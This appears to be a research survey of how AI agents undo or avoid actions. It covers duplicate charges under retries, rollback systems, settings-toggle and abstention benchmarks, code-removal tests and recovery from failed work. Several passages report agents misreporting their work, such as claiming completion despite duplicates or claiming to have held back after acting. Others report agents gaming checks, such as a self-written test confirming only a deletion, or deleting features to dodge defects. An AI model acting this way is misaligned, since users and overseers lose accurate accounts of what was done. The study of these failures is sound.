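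Both studies tested Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *UndoBench*, 65.6% of its trials under plain retry produced a duplicate. In Li's study, when it made its own decisions, 14% did for faults that an immediate check could resolve. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the services and faults differ and Li asked for every action to happen exactly once. Still, together with the effect of automatic retries within Li's study, they suggest that much of Gemini's low score in *UndoBench* came from the retry rule.

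Removing the request for exactly one of everything also raised the duplicate rate for faults that a check could resolve, from 4% to 7% for the leading models and from 29% to 51% for the weaker ones.

Even careful checking doesn't prevent duplicates when the first request is still being processed. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It checked the recent posts, found nothing and published again. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first attempt, so the announcement was posted twice, and the agent reported the task as completed. The leading models produced duplicates in 56% of such cases.

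Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this problem in general. Suppose an agent always completes the task by time *T* if its first request is lost, which means sending a second request by then. Suppose new entries also take time λ to become visible to the agent. If the first request is late and takes effect more than *T* + λ after the timeout, the agent will have seen exactly what it would have seen if the request had been lost, so it sends the second request and both take effect. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. With simulated delays between 40 seconds and two hours, a harness that waited an hour before checking got only 84% of runs right.

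Idempotency keys solve the problem because the delayed original request and the repeat carry the same key. The table shows how often four models produced duplicates when they made their own decisions, first with the original services and then with services that all accepted keys.

| Fault | Few services accept keys | All services accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation lost | 9% | 4% |
| Error message although the change went through | 21% | 6% |
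| Batch of changes only half completed | 25% | 0% |
| Request still on its way | 61% | 9% |
| Network delivers the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The agents attached a key in 98% of runs once every service offered one. Most of the remaining duplicates with late requests came from agents that had sent the first request without a key, and a few came from agents that changed the key when they retried.

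How much the model and the service's rules each contribute to duplicates therefore depends on the fault. When a check can reveal what happened, Li attributes 53% of the explained variation in duplicates to the model and 30% to the rules, such as whether the service accepts keys. When a check can't, the rules account for 81% and the model for 8%. The *UndoBench* result with keys on every server fits this pattern, but *UndoBench* alone would make the model look less important than it is.

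Agents rarely noticed the duplicates they caused. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. This limits how often agents reverse duplicates unprompted, however skilled they are at undoing things. The agents had tools to refund a charge, delete a post and cancel a deployment, but an agent that doesn't know about a second charge has no reason to refund it. Like Sah and colleagues, Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later makes up for it, reasoning that a refunded double charge was still a charge.

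One of Li's 12 tasks requires compensation. The agent must refund a duplicate charge, leave the original alone and send an email about it. In a comparison without faults, six models completed all 12 tasks correctly under both wordings of the instructions. Each model therefore ran the refund task twice, with the charge to refund clearly specified. This suggests that these models have no trouble with simple compensation when instructed to do it. However, they also completed every forward task, so the comparison is too easy to reveal a gap in either direction.

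### Sagas and compensating transactions

Sah and colleagues left two established remedies out of their main comparison. One is restoring a saved copy of the system, which they couldn't do with a remote payment service. The other is calling ready-made inverse actions, which their agents didn't have. Other researchers have built software that provides one of these remedies, so that the model doesn't have to work out every reversal itself.

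The saga, Garcia-Molina and Salem's scheme for long transactions, pairs each step *T*<sub>i</sub> with a ready-made inverse action, the compensating transaction *C*<sub>i</sub>. If step *T*<sub>j</sub> fails, the software runs *C*<sub>j−1</sub>, …, *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>, working backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts this scheme to groups of AI agents. In its example, agents arranging a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne book the outward flight, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and the flight home, in that order. If the hotel in Cologne is full, the software cancels the train, then the hotel in Berlin, then the outward flight. Each cancellation follows the provider's terms and may cost a fee, so these steps compensate for the bookings but may not restore the traveller's original bank balance.

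The software stores the information needed to cancel bookings, such as booking numbers, deadlines and the dependencies between bookings. The agents still have to plan the trip and, after a cancellation, decide what to book instead. Somebody also has to define a correct compensating transaction for each step. In the travel example, the designers did this in advance, so the model never had to work out that it could undo a room booking by cancelling it.

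In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested four language models on four scheduling problems and discussed the answers case by case. They didn't measure how often compensation succeeds, and none of the problems involves a real booking or cancellation. In one, a traffic accident at 1:00 disrupts several wedding guests' journeys. DeepSeek R1 responded with a new plan in which a driver set off for the airport at 1:05, although under the original plan he had arrived there at 12:40. An agent that loses track of what has already happened can't reliably undo it. A permanent log outside the model is a sensible remedy, but the examples don't show how much it helps.

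Kang and colleagues provide a rough measurement by comparing a simplified version of this scheme with their own guardrail. The simplified version raised the average scores of four of six models on simulated airline tasks but lowered the scores of five of the six on retail tasks. These scores measure task completion, so they don't show whether the compensations worked.

### An undo agent for cloud services

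*STRATUS* (Chen, 2025) describes a system in which several specialised agents find and repair faults in cloud services. Because a repair can make matters worse, for instance by restarting a component that others depend on, the system treats each attempt as a transaction it can reverse. Kang and colleagues explain that a separate undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken. The system keeps the repair or the undo agent reverts it, depending on a measure of how severe the problem is.

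The reversal is meant to return the cloud service to its condition before the failed repair, with the original fault still present. The other agents then have to diagnose that fault and choose something else to try. Because the severity measure triggers the reversal, the system doesn't depend on the repairing agent to detect and report its mistake.

On two sets of cloud repair problems, AIOpsLab and ITBench, the system solved at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents. That improvement reflects the whole system, including its agents for detection and diagnosis. Chen argues that reversible transactions make it safe for agents to try one repair after another. If so, undoing would also help agents complete more repairs, a benefit that a test of restoration alone would miss.

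### Returning to a checkpoint

Files on a machine that the harness controls are easier to restore, because the harness can save them before each step. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves both the working folder and the agent's context, which is the record of instructions, actions and results that the model works from. When the agent decides it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint from a list and writes a note about what it has learned. The software then restores deleted files, removes files created since the checkpoint and reverses other edits. It also returns the context to that checkpoint and adds the note.

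The agent never has to work out how to reverse an edit, but it still has to recognise that it is stuck, choose a checkpoint from before the mistake and write a useful note. A poor choice of checkpoint would either throw away good work or keep the error.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. After each submission, the agent learned which requirement it had failed to meet. The researchers compared rewinding with three alternatives: continuing from the current state, starting over with notes from earlier attempts, and continuing with a second model that blocked unsafe actions. Rewinding produced the highest success rate and the most progress with both models. Agents that continued without the second model were the first to stop improving.

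This is indirect evidence that agents struggle to repair their own earlier work. An agent that continues can fix its mistakes only through further edits, though every task could be solved without rewinding. However, rewinding also removes the failed attempt from the context, which may help the model think of a different approach even if the files were easy to repair. Testing an agent that received restored files but kept its full context would help separate the two effects.

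An agent may also fail to notice that it is stuck. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore let the agent request a rollback but have a separate reviewer, also a language model, decide whether to grant it. The reviewer also inspects the work periodically, and more often when it sees signs of trouble such as repeated actions. If it decides on a rollback, another component finds the stretch of work that probably caused the failure, then chooses the latest checkpoint at which the obstacle was absent, to preserve as much good work as possible.

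The software restores the environment and the agent's recent history but keeps a separate memory of the failed attempt. Suppose an agent in a simulated office reserves a meeting room, finds that it has no projector and goes back to a point before the reservation. Knowing that the room has no projector is still useful, but a record that the agent has reserved it would now be false and could mislead the agent. The memory therefore holds the goal, general facts about the environment, the history of earlier attempts and the reasons for the latest failure, but no description of the current state.

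Across three sets of long tasks, the method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the other methods. Yu and colleagues also prove that the best possible version of their system does at least as well as any system with fewer choices about how far to go back, because it can always make the same choices. The proof doesn't show that a real reviewer will choose well.

Like *WebRollback*, *AgentRewind* can't take back a payment or an email, because it restores only the working folder and the agent's context. Restoring an agent can even cause duplicate actions, because the agent may no longer have a record of what it completed. In an experiment in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents restored to a checkpoint repeated an outside action in all 10 trials, while agents that had not been restored repeated it in none.

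## Switching settings on and off, and leaving them alone

A switch in a phone's settings is about the easiest thing to undo, because the tap that turned it on also turns it off. If agents did worse in one direction, the cause would have to be how they read the screen or the instruction. *See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on thousands of such switches and found a wide gap in performance between tapping a switch and leaving it alone. This result does not show whether turning a switch off is harder for agents than turning it on.

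### Two instructions for every screenshot

Each test gives an agent a screenshot of a phone and an instruction. If the screenshot shows that Wi-Fi is on, an agent told to turn it off needs to tap, while an agent told to turn it on should declare the task complete without tapping anything. If Wi-Fi is off, the correct responses are reversed.

Wu and colleagues took their screenshots from six public datasets, with over 90% coming from Android in the Wild. They used a parsing program to find clickable elements that the datasets hadn't marked. Two vision models, GLM-4V and Qwen-2-VL-72B, then separately labelled whether each element was a switch, what it controlled and whether it was on. The researchers kept only the cases where both models' labels matched, which left 40,918 screenshots. Each screenshot has two instructions, making 81,836 examples, of which 8,184 are for testing and the rest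 for training.

In a hand check of 100 labels, the two models were right 81% and 80% of the time. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are these rates and the models make their mistakes independently, the share of correct labels among those they agree on is

*p* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> / (*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

or roughly 95%. A second hand check, of 200 finished examples, found that 91% of the on/off labels were right, perhaps because the models sometimes make the same mistake. A wrong label swaps the right answers to the two instructions. It therefore affects both halves of the test equally and can't by itself create a gap between them.

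### Finding the switch and deciding whether to tap it

The table shows the results without any extra training or prompting. The last six models have downloadable weights.

| Model | Taps when a tap is needed | Taps the right switch when needed | Taps when no tap is needed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 15.3% | 36.1% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 6.6% | 48.8% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 21.9% | 60.1% | 30.3% |
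| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 96.2% | 53.9% | 20.7% | 66.4% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 95.4% | 60.0% | 30.7% | 64.1% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 97.6% | 49.3% | 40.4% | 54.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 95.0% | 49.0% | 39.2% | 53.6% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 94.3% | 54.9% | 48.3% | 47.5% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 98.5% | 52.1% | 64.1% | 44.0% |

The models tapped in 21% to 64% of tests where no tap was needed, but every model wrongly declared the task complete in less than 4% of tests where one was needed. Qwen-2-VL-72B did best, but some of its lead may come from being scored against labels it helped produce.

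Poor aim accounts for much of why GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini scored low overall. GPT-5 chose correctly between tapping and finishing in 75% of tests, but it rarely hit the right switch. All three models used a prompt written for UI-TARS, and its unfamiliar way of giving coordinates may have worsened their aim. Poor aim also limited the harm from needless taps. GPT-5 tapped in 36% of the tests that required no tap, but it hit the switch in only 3% of them. OS-Atlas, which had better aim, hit it in 29%.

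*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that tapping in the right place is a separate problem. It tested models of a similar age on a wider range of controls, including sliders and date pickers. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a hint about where to tap raised its rate of reaching the exact setting by 14.9 points.

An agent can tap a switch needlessly because it misreads the switch, or it can read the switch correctly and tap anyway. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues told the open models whether the switch was on. Qwen-2-VL-72B's needless taps fell from 20.7% to 7.7%, so misreading had caused most of them. But two smaller models, OS-Atlas and AgentCPM, still tapped needlessly in 61.7% and 30.0% of tests, hardly less than before, even though they had been told that the setting was already as the user wanted.

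The researchers didn't give the proprietary models this information, but they did try prompting them to pay attention to the switch's state. GPT-5's needless taps fell from 36% to 15% and Gemini's from 60% to 33%. GPT-5 also became slightly less likely to tap when it should, with its rate falling from 92% to 87%. Since a reminder alone helped so much, many of the needless taps probably came from a tendency to act rather than an inability to read the switch.

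### No separate scores for "on" and "off"

Tests that require a tap and tests that require none both include "turn on" and "turn off" instructions, so an agent could show the whole gap between the two kinds of test even if it turned things off as reliably as it turned them on. Neither the paper nor its appendix splits the scores by direction. The benchmark is public and every instruction names its direction, so other researchers could run the agents and calculate the split. They still would not be comparing matched pairs, because each screenshot shows a switch in only one state, and the "turn on" tests that require a tap therefore use different screens from the "turn off" tests that do.

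An agent that habitually taps switches needlessly can still fail to restore settings. Suppose it has changed three of a phone's five privacy settings, and the user asks for all five to be put back as they were. If the agent taps every switch, it restores those three but wrongly changes the other two.

In a live example from the paper, OS-Atlas was told to turn Wi-Fi on when it was already on. It read the switch as off and tapped it, then kept turning Wi-Fi on and off until the task failed. Every second tap turned Wi-Fi back on, but the agent didn't recognise that the task was done.

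### Stating the setting before acting

Wu and colleagues then trained four of the open models to reason in three steps before acting. The agent states the current setting, states the setting the user wants, and compares the two to decide whether to tap. The training data mixed the switch examples with ordinary phone tasks so that the agents would use this routine only where it applied. The table shows the scores before and after training.

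| Model | Correct overall | Taps when no tap is needed | Taps the right switch when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 44.0% → 79.7% | 64.1% → 3.5% | 52.1% → 63.0% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 47.5% → 77.9% | 48.3% → 3.5% | 54.9% → 59.2% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 53.6% → 77.6% | 39.2% → 3.7% | 49.0% → 58.9% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 64.1% → 79.0% | 30.7% → 2.5% | 60.0% → 60.5% |

Overall accuracy rose by more than 30 points for two of the four models. Most of the gain came from learning to leave switches alone. UI-TARS, for example, improved by 57 points on tests that required no tap and by only 4 on those that did. Prompting the models to follow the same steps without training helped less. UI-TARS gained 15 points and AgentCPM almost none.

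It is less clear how much the stated reasoning contributed. When the researchers trained OS-Atlas without the step about the current setting, it still reached 73.4%, and without the step about the wanted setting it reached 73.9%, so removing either step alone left most of the improvement in place. They didn't test a version trained on the same examples with neither step, which would show how much an agent gains just from practising on tasks where the right answer is to do nothing.

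The trained agents also chose the labelled response in about 96% of tests, although the hand check found that only 91% of the on/off labels were right. An agent that read every switch perfectly would match about 91% of the labels, so the trained agents have probably learned some of the labelling models' mistakes. Their true accuracy is likely to be lower than the table suggests.

The gain carried over unevenly to 20 live tasks on a simulated Android phone. OS-Atlas went from 2 completed tasks to 11, AgentCPM from 4 to 8.5 (two-part tasks could earn half marks) and UI-TARS only from 7 to 8. In just four tasks, the setting was already correct at the start, the situation where training had helped most on screenshots. Another 14 tasks form seven pairs, such as turning YouTube captions on and turning them off. Comparing results within these pairs would come close to testing for a reversal gap,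 but the paper reports only the totals.

### Newer agents and other mistaken requests

The toggle study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the newer results come from other tests. AndroidWorld, a benchmark of live phone tasks, includes turning Wi-Fi and Bluetooth on and off, as well as versions in which the setting is already correct. *K^2-Agent* (2026) gives results for six agents, all of which turned Wi-Fi on when asked. Five also passed the task in which Wi-Fi was already off and had to stay off. Midscene's *AndroidWorld Benchmark Report* lists passes on all four Bluetooth tasks, and *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports 100% on the whole benchmark.

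These simple switches are now too easy to show whether the best agents are worse at turning settings off than on. The results also don't prove that agents have lost the tendency to tap, because the benchmark checks the state of the phone, and an agent that turned Wi-Fi on and then off again would probably pass. Some agents are also told in advance when they can leave a setting alone. The prompt in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) says that the agent can simply finish if, for example, Wi-Fi is already on.

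Agents do much worse when the request is mistaken. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) altered ordinary phone instructions so that they contradicted themselves or the screen. An agent might be told to save a file by tapping "delete", or to tap a red button when every button is blue. The right response is to stop and report failure. GPT-5 handled 76% of the ordinary instructions correctly, but only 4% of the self-contradictory ones and 1% of those that contradicted the screen. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70%, 31% and 12%. Agents sometimes mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and then acted anyway.

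As in the toggle study, a prompt made a large difference. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 to check first whether the instruction made sense, it correctly handled 51% of one kind of mistaken instruction and 48% of the other, and its score on ordinary instructions didn't change.

The same tendency appears in programming. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave five models 200 coding tasks that required no change to the code, such as bug reports about problems that had already been fixed. The agents proposed unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The researchers call this an "action bias" and found that agents reliably considered doing nothing only when the instructions presented it as a way to succeed. They see this as a sign that current training leaves agents too dependent on human guidance.

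### Tasks to do and tasks to decline

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the choice between acting and holding back across a wider range of work, including travel bookings, bank transfers and file management. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and either decline the other or ask for clarification. The second task differs from the first by one change to the instruction, the tools or the environment, such as leaving out a necessary detail or making a tool fail partway through.

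For tasks that change something, the checker searches the log for the critical action, such as sending an email. A language model also judges whether the agent's final message is a refusal. An agent that should decline must avoid the action and say it is declining. The main score, paired accuracy, counts a pair only if the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

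Liu and colleagues ran 17 models in four harnesses, once per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy (59.5%), just above Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%), and GPT-4o had the lowest (33.0%). On average, the models succeeded at 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they should decline. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at declining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, with 91.7% for acting and 43.6% for declining. The test doesn't include later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which Li found to be careful about repeating uncertain actions.

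Being better at completing tasks didn't make models better at holding back. Even counting only pairs where the model completed the first task, the median model failed to decline the second 41% of the time. Models were also no more careful with tasks that would change something than with tasks that only asked for information.

Part of the average 21-point difference comes from agents that held back silently. In 17.8% of the runs that called for a refusal, the agent took no critical action but didn't tell the user it was declining, which the benchmark counts as a failure. If these runs counted as successes, the success rate for refusing would be about 78%, close to the 81% for acting. These runs left the user uninformed, but they don't show a bias towards acting.

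The opposite mismatch is rarer. In 115 runs, or 2.6%, the agent took an action it should have avoided and then claimed to have held back, which Liu and colleagues call "post-hoc abstention". GPT-5.1 did this in 10.1% of the runs in which it should have declined to change something, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%. This mismatch is more dangerous because a user who believes the agent's claim has no reason to ask for a reversal.

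In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which would leave a real traveller with no flight. An agent that then restored the original booking would still fail, just as an agent that repairs its damage still fails in *UndoBench*. Cancelling a flight undoes a booking, so here the agents were too quick to undo something.

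## Adding code, removing it and taking over failed work

Git records changes to a project in sets called commits. The command "git revert" undoes a chosen commit by deleting the lines it added and restoring the lines it deleted. An agent can run this command as easily as a person can, so if agents are weak at undoing code, the weakness is most likely to show where the command isn't enough, usually because other code has come to depend on the change.

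### Why "git revert" is not always enough

Suppose an online shop adds gift cards in a single commit. The commit creates a file with two functions, one that looks up a card's balance and one that rounds amounts to the nearest cent. It also adds a line to the checkout page that calls the balance function. If the shop decides the next morning to drop gift cards, "git revert" puts every file back exactly as it was.

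Three months later, the same command no longer works so well. One later commit has rewritten the checkout line to allow for discounts. Another has added a page that pays refunds onto gift cards, and a third uses the rounding function to calculate tax. Git now stops at the checkout page because the line it should delete has changed, and someone has to resolve the conflict. But it still deletes the gift-card file. The refunds page and the tax calculation are in files that the original commit never touched, so Git gives no warning that both now call functions that don't exist.

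An agent that removes the feature by hand has to find these connections and decide what to do about each one. The rounding function must stay. The refunds page needs another way to pay people, and choosing one is a business decision that can't be made from the code alone. The database is harder. The original commit probably included a migration (a script that changes a database's structure) that added a column for card balances. Reverting the commit removes the script from the project but leaves the column in the running database. A reverse migration could delete the column, but that would also delete the only record of money that customers have already paid.

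There appears to be no published experiment on how well agents reverse database migrations, and very little research on how well they revert code changes. *GitGoodBench* (2025) tests other Git skills, namely reorganising commits, splitting changes into separate commits and resolving merge conflicts. The way agents commit their work also affects how easily anyone can undo it. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) points out that one large commit can contain the same changes as a series of small ones but is harder to revert selectively.

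*Skill Issue* (2026), a study of instruction files for coding agents, comes closest to testing whether a model can revert an old change while keeping later work. To create practice tasks, the researchers had a language model revert old pull requests (proposed sets of changes) in a project's current code. The model tended to remove the code that used a change but leave the code that implemented it. A check of 280 of these reversions rejected 56. In 26 cases, the model had deleted the only call to a function but left the function itself, and in 36 it had removed an import that the remaining code still needed (six had both defects). The check looked only for these two mistakes, so the other 224 reversions were not necessarily correct.

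### Finding and deleting old code

*RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested removal by hand on a larger scale. The researchers took the current versions of 34 open-source Python projects and pasted back in code that the developers had deleted. If this made at least one working test file fail, they kept the result as a task. The agent has to find the old code and delete it without damaging anything else. It can't look up the answer or run "git revert", because the researchers removed the project's history. The old code averages 257 lines spread over 16 files.

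The table shows the results on all 200 tasks. An agent resolves a task only if every test file passes at the end.

| Model | Tasks resolved | Average share of old lines deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.5% | 71.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.5% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 13.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.0% | 14.3% |

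GPT-6 Astra deleted about three-quarters of the old lines but resolved fewer than a quarter of the tasks. It submitted all 154 of its failures as finished work, so the one-hour limit didn't cause them. DeepSeek, by contrast, ran out of time in 62% of its failures.

Agents also deleted code that the project still needed. In 115 runs, they broke a test file that had worked before. Kimi K3, for example, deleted a method that the current version relied on, then wrote and passed a test that checked only that the method was gone.

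*RepoClean* has no matching forward task. *FeatureBench* (2026) comes close to one, since it removes a feature from a project and has an agent rebuild it. But nobody appears to have had the same agents add and remove the same feature, so we can't report a reversal gap. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 23% on *RepoClean* with scores on ordinary programming benchmarks, such as the 89.9% that Yuan and colleagues cite for Claude Opus 5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, would be misleading because the models and tasks differ, and a *RepoClean* task typically requires dozens of test files to pass. The *RepoClean* results show that leading agents often fail to remove old, unfamiliar code cleanly, but not that the same agents would have found it easier to add that code.

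Agents do much better when they know what to remove. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes a system that retires feature flags at the delivery company DoorDash. Feature flags are switches in the code that turn a feature on or off. Once a feature is permanently on, its flag is no longer needed. Retiring the flag is winding down rather than restoration, because the feature stays and only the switch and the unused alternative code are removed.

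The system looks up each flag's current setting, and an engineer confirms which behaviour to keep. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 then edits the code and runs the tests. Of the 50 most recent removals, reviewers accepted 31 (62%) at the first attempt and another 14 after a revision. All six of the simplest removals succeeded at the first attempt. In the five that failed, the code passed the flag's value through a long chain of methods, and the agent missed one or two links, a mistake like overlooking the refunds page in the shop example. Chandratre and Datar work for DoorDash and evaluated their own system, but reviewers' acceptance of the changes is a reasonably practical measure. They didn't test agents on adding flags.

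Unlike the DoorDash agents, the *RepoClean* agents had no name to search for. When Yuan and colleagues told three models which files contained old code, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose from 15.0% to 27.5% on a subset of 40 tasks. The other two models' results changed by only one task each, one up and one down, so finding the right files is only part of the problem.

Sometimes the code itself doesn't determine how much of it should be removed. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*, tested four coding agents on 387 real cases in which developers had removed logging code, which records what a program does as it runs. At least 95.6% of the agents' outputs were valid, but only 11.1% to 19.6% removed the same logging code as the developers and left unrelated code alone. Agents sometimes removed too little and sometimes too much. Showing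 them the developers' commit messages and discussions raised the match rate by about 9 to 11 percentage points. Some of the shortfall therefore came from agents having to guess what the developers wanted, and is weak evidence of how well they can delete code.

Dead code, which the program never uses or reaches, needs less guesswork. *DCE-LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a specialised system that finds such code with an F1 score above 94%, and reports that GPT-4o did much worse. The F1 score penalises both missed lines and false alarms.

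### A preference for adding or an inability to remove

An agent might leave old code in place because it prefers to add things or because it can't work out what to remove. Psychologists have studied this preference in people. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams et al., 2021) reports eight experiments in which people had to improve or change something, either by adding or by taking away. They were less likely to find a better solution that involved taking something away if the task didn't hint at that option, if they had only one attempt, or if they had to think about something else at the same time. The researchers conclude that people search for additions by default and so overlook removals.

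In *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024) later repeated two of the tasks, one with Lego and one with patterns on a grid, and only partly confirmed the original results. They also found that children aged nine and ten overlooked subtraction more often than adults did.

Language models show a similar preference for adding. In *More is More* (2024), Santagata and De Nobili found that most of the models they tested favoured additions, for example when improving a soup recipe, although the preference weakened as the ingredient list grew. In *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (2026), Uhler, Jordan and colleagues asked people and two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to make a grid pattern symmetrical and to revise a summary. Both people and models mostly added, and the models did so more.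 When removing took fewer steps than adding, people added less often, but GPT-4 added more often. GPT-4o added less often in the writing task but not in the grid task.

These tasks test a preference, because clearing a square is no harder than filling one. They also have no earlier state to restore, so they are only loosely related to undoing. Code is a better way to test whether the preference matters in practice.

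*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written fixes with those of human developers on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. It covered 197 tasks that five models had all solved and in which the developer had deleted code. On average, the models failed to make 28% to 35% of the developer's deletions. They usually edited the right file but removed the exact line the developer had removed only about half the time. In 29% of all the passing fixes, the model kept the logic that the developer had removed and added a condition to bypass it.

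The developer's fix isn't the only correct one, so a retained line isn't necessarily a mistake. But the benchmark's tests rarely check for retained lines. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added such a check to 34 tasks that involved a lot of deletion, the success rate of four newer models fell from 63.2% to 41.9%.

Agents leave some of their own unneeded code behind too. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that 2,717 of the 15,191 separate pieces of code in agents' successful fixes (18%) were unnecessary. Some may be left over from ideas that didn't work. The researchers wrote a prompt that tells agents to revert an edit as soon as the idea behind it proves wrong. Testing it would have been a good way to learn whether a reminder makes agents undo more, but they didn't run the experiment.

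Yuan and colleagues ran a comparison that helps separate preference from inability. When they replaced the instruction to clean up old code with a general request to repair the project, the share of old code that three models deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol's share fell from 69.5% to 37.2%, but it fully repaired just as many projects. So these models can delete much more than they do when nobody mentions deletion. But even when the instruction did mention it, they resolved at most 20% of the tasks, so a change of preference would still leave most of the tasks unresolved.

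The same is true of tasks that consist only of deletion. Ebrahimi and colleagues collected 200 of these from real commits, deliberately choosing hard ones with deletions in at least three places. Models received the whole file and a request describing what to remove. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 79% of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol in 74%, and the weakest of the 12 models in 18%. Telling five of the models explicitly to delete the code rather than work around it changed their success rates by at most 2.5 points in either direction. Giving them the exact lines to delete raised all five rates, by 6.5 to 31.5 points. Their main difficulty was therefore working out where the deletion should begin and end. But even with the exact lines, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.5% of the time, mostly because it deleted too much or added something.

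In other circumstances, agents delete too readily. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) planted defects in pull requests and told agents to fix any problems that the changes introduced. Anthropic's Fable removed the new feature altogether in 44 of 125 runs (35%), and Sonnet did so in 31. The defect was usually in a newly added file, so deleting the file got rid of it. When a tool reported missing features, Fable never removed the new feature and Sonnet removed it only twice.

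A general preference for adding doesn't easily explain why the same kind of agent deletes too little in one experiment and too much in another. A simpler explanation is that agents take the shortest route that seems to satisfy the request. Deleting a new file that nothing depends on is less work than repairing it. When other code might need an old line, adding a condition around the line is less work than finding out whether it is needed. This would explain both results, but none of the studies tests it directly.

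### Taking over a failed attempt

Agents also have to deal with unwanted code when a failed attempt at a task has left its changes behind. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), by Letta, a company that develops AI agents, describes a test of this. Letta had a weak model, GPT-4o mini, attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which an agent operates a computer by typing commands. It then gave five stronger models the environments left by the failed attempts, along with the commands that had produced them.

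The five models averaged 26.3% on the original benchmark and 11.2% on the inherited tasks, and their ranking changed. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest from a fresh start (34.8%) but came third on inherited work. GPT-5 came first on inherited work despite scoring only 20.2% from a fresh start.

Some of the drop in the average may reflect the choice of tasks, because Letta kept only those that GPT-4o mini had failed. This is less likely to explain the new ranking, since every model faced the same tasks. With only five models, though, a few lucky runs could also change the order. The *Recovery-Bench* workshop abstract treats recovery as a distinct measure of performance. The result counts against the idea that skill at fresh tasks determines skill at repair, but models could still be generally weak at repair, because GPT-5 could rank first of five without handling inherited work well.

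Seeing the earlier agent's commands also made models perform worse. They did best with the environment alone, less well with a summary of the earlier agent's work, and worst with the full record. A record of completed steps can be harmless, though, if the steps were correct. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), agents that received a structured record of progress repeated a completed update in only two of 114 cases.

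A newer study, *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has a better comparison. It ran five models on the same tasks, both from a fresh start and from what a failed attempt had left behind. In the second case, the earlier agent had declared the work complete, and the new agent received the original request with no hint that anything was wrong. The table shows the success rates on the benchmarks DeepSWE (90 tasks in code projects) and Terminal-Bench (21 tasks).

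| Model | DeepSWE, fresh | DeepSWE, inherited | Terminal-Bench, fresh | Terminal-Bench, inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Every model did worse with inherited work, by at least 20 percentage points. The ranking on DeepSWE changed here too, with Qwen last from a fresh start and second with inherited work. The size of the drop varied a great deal and didn't follow from the models' ordinary scores. These drops show a weakness at recovery, so they are not reversal gaps.

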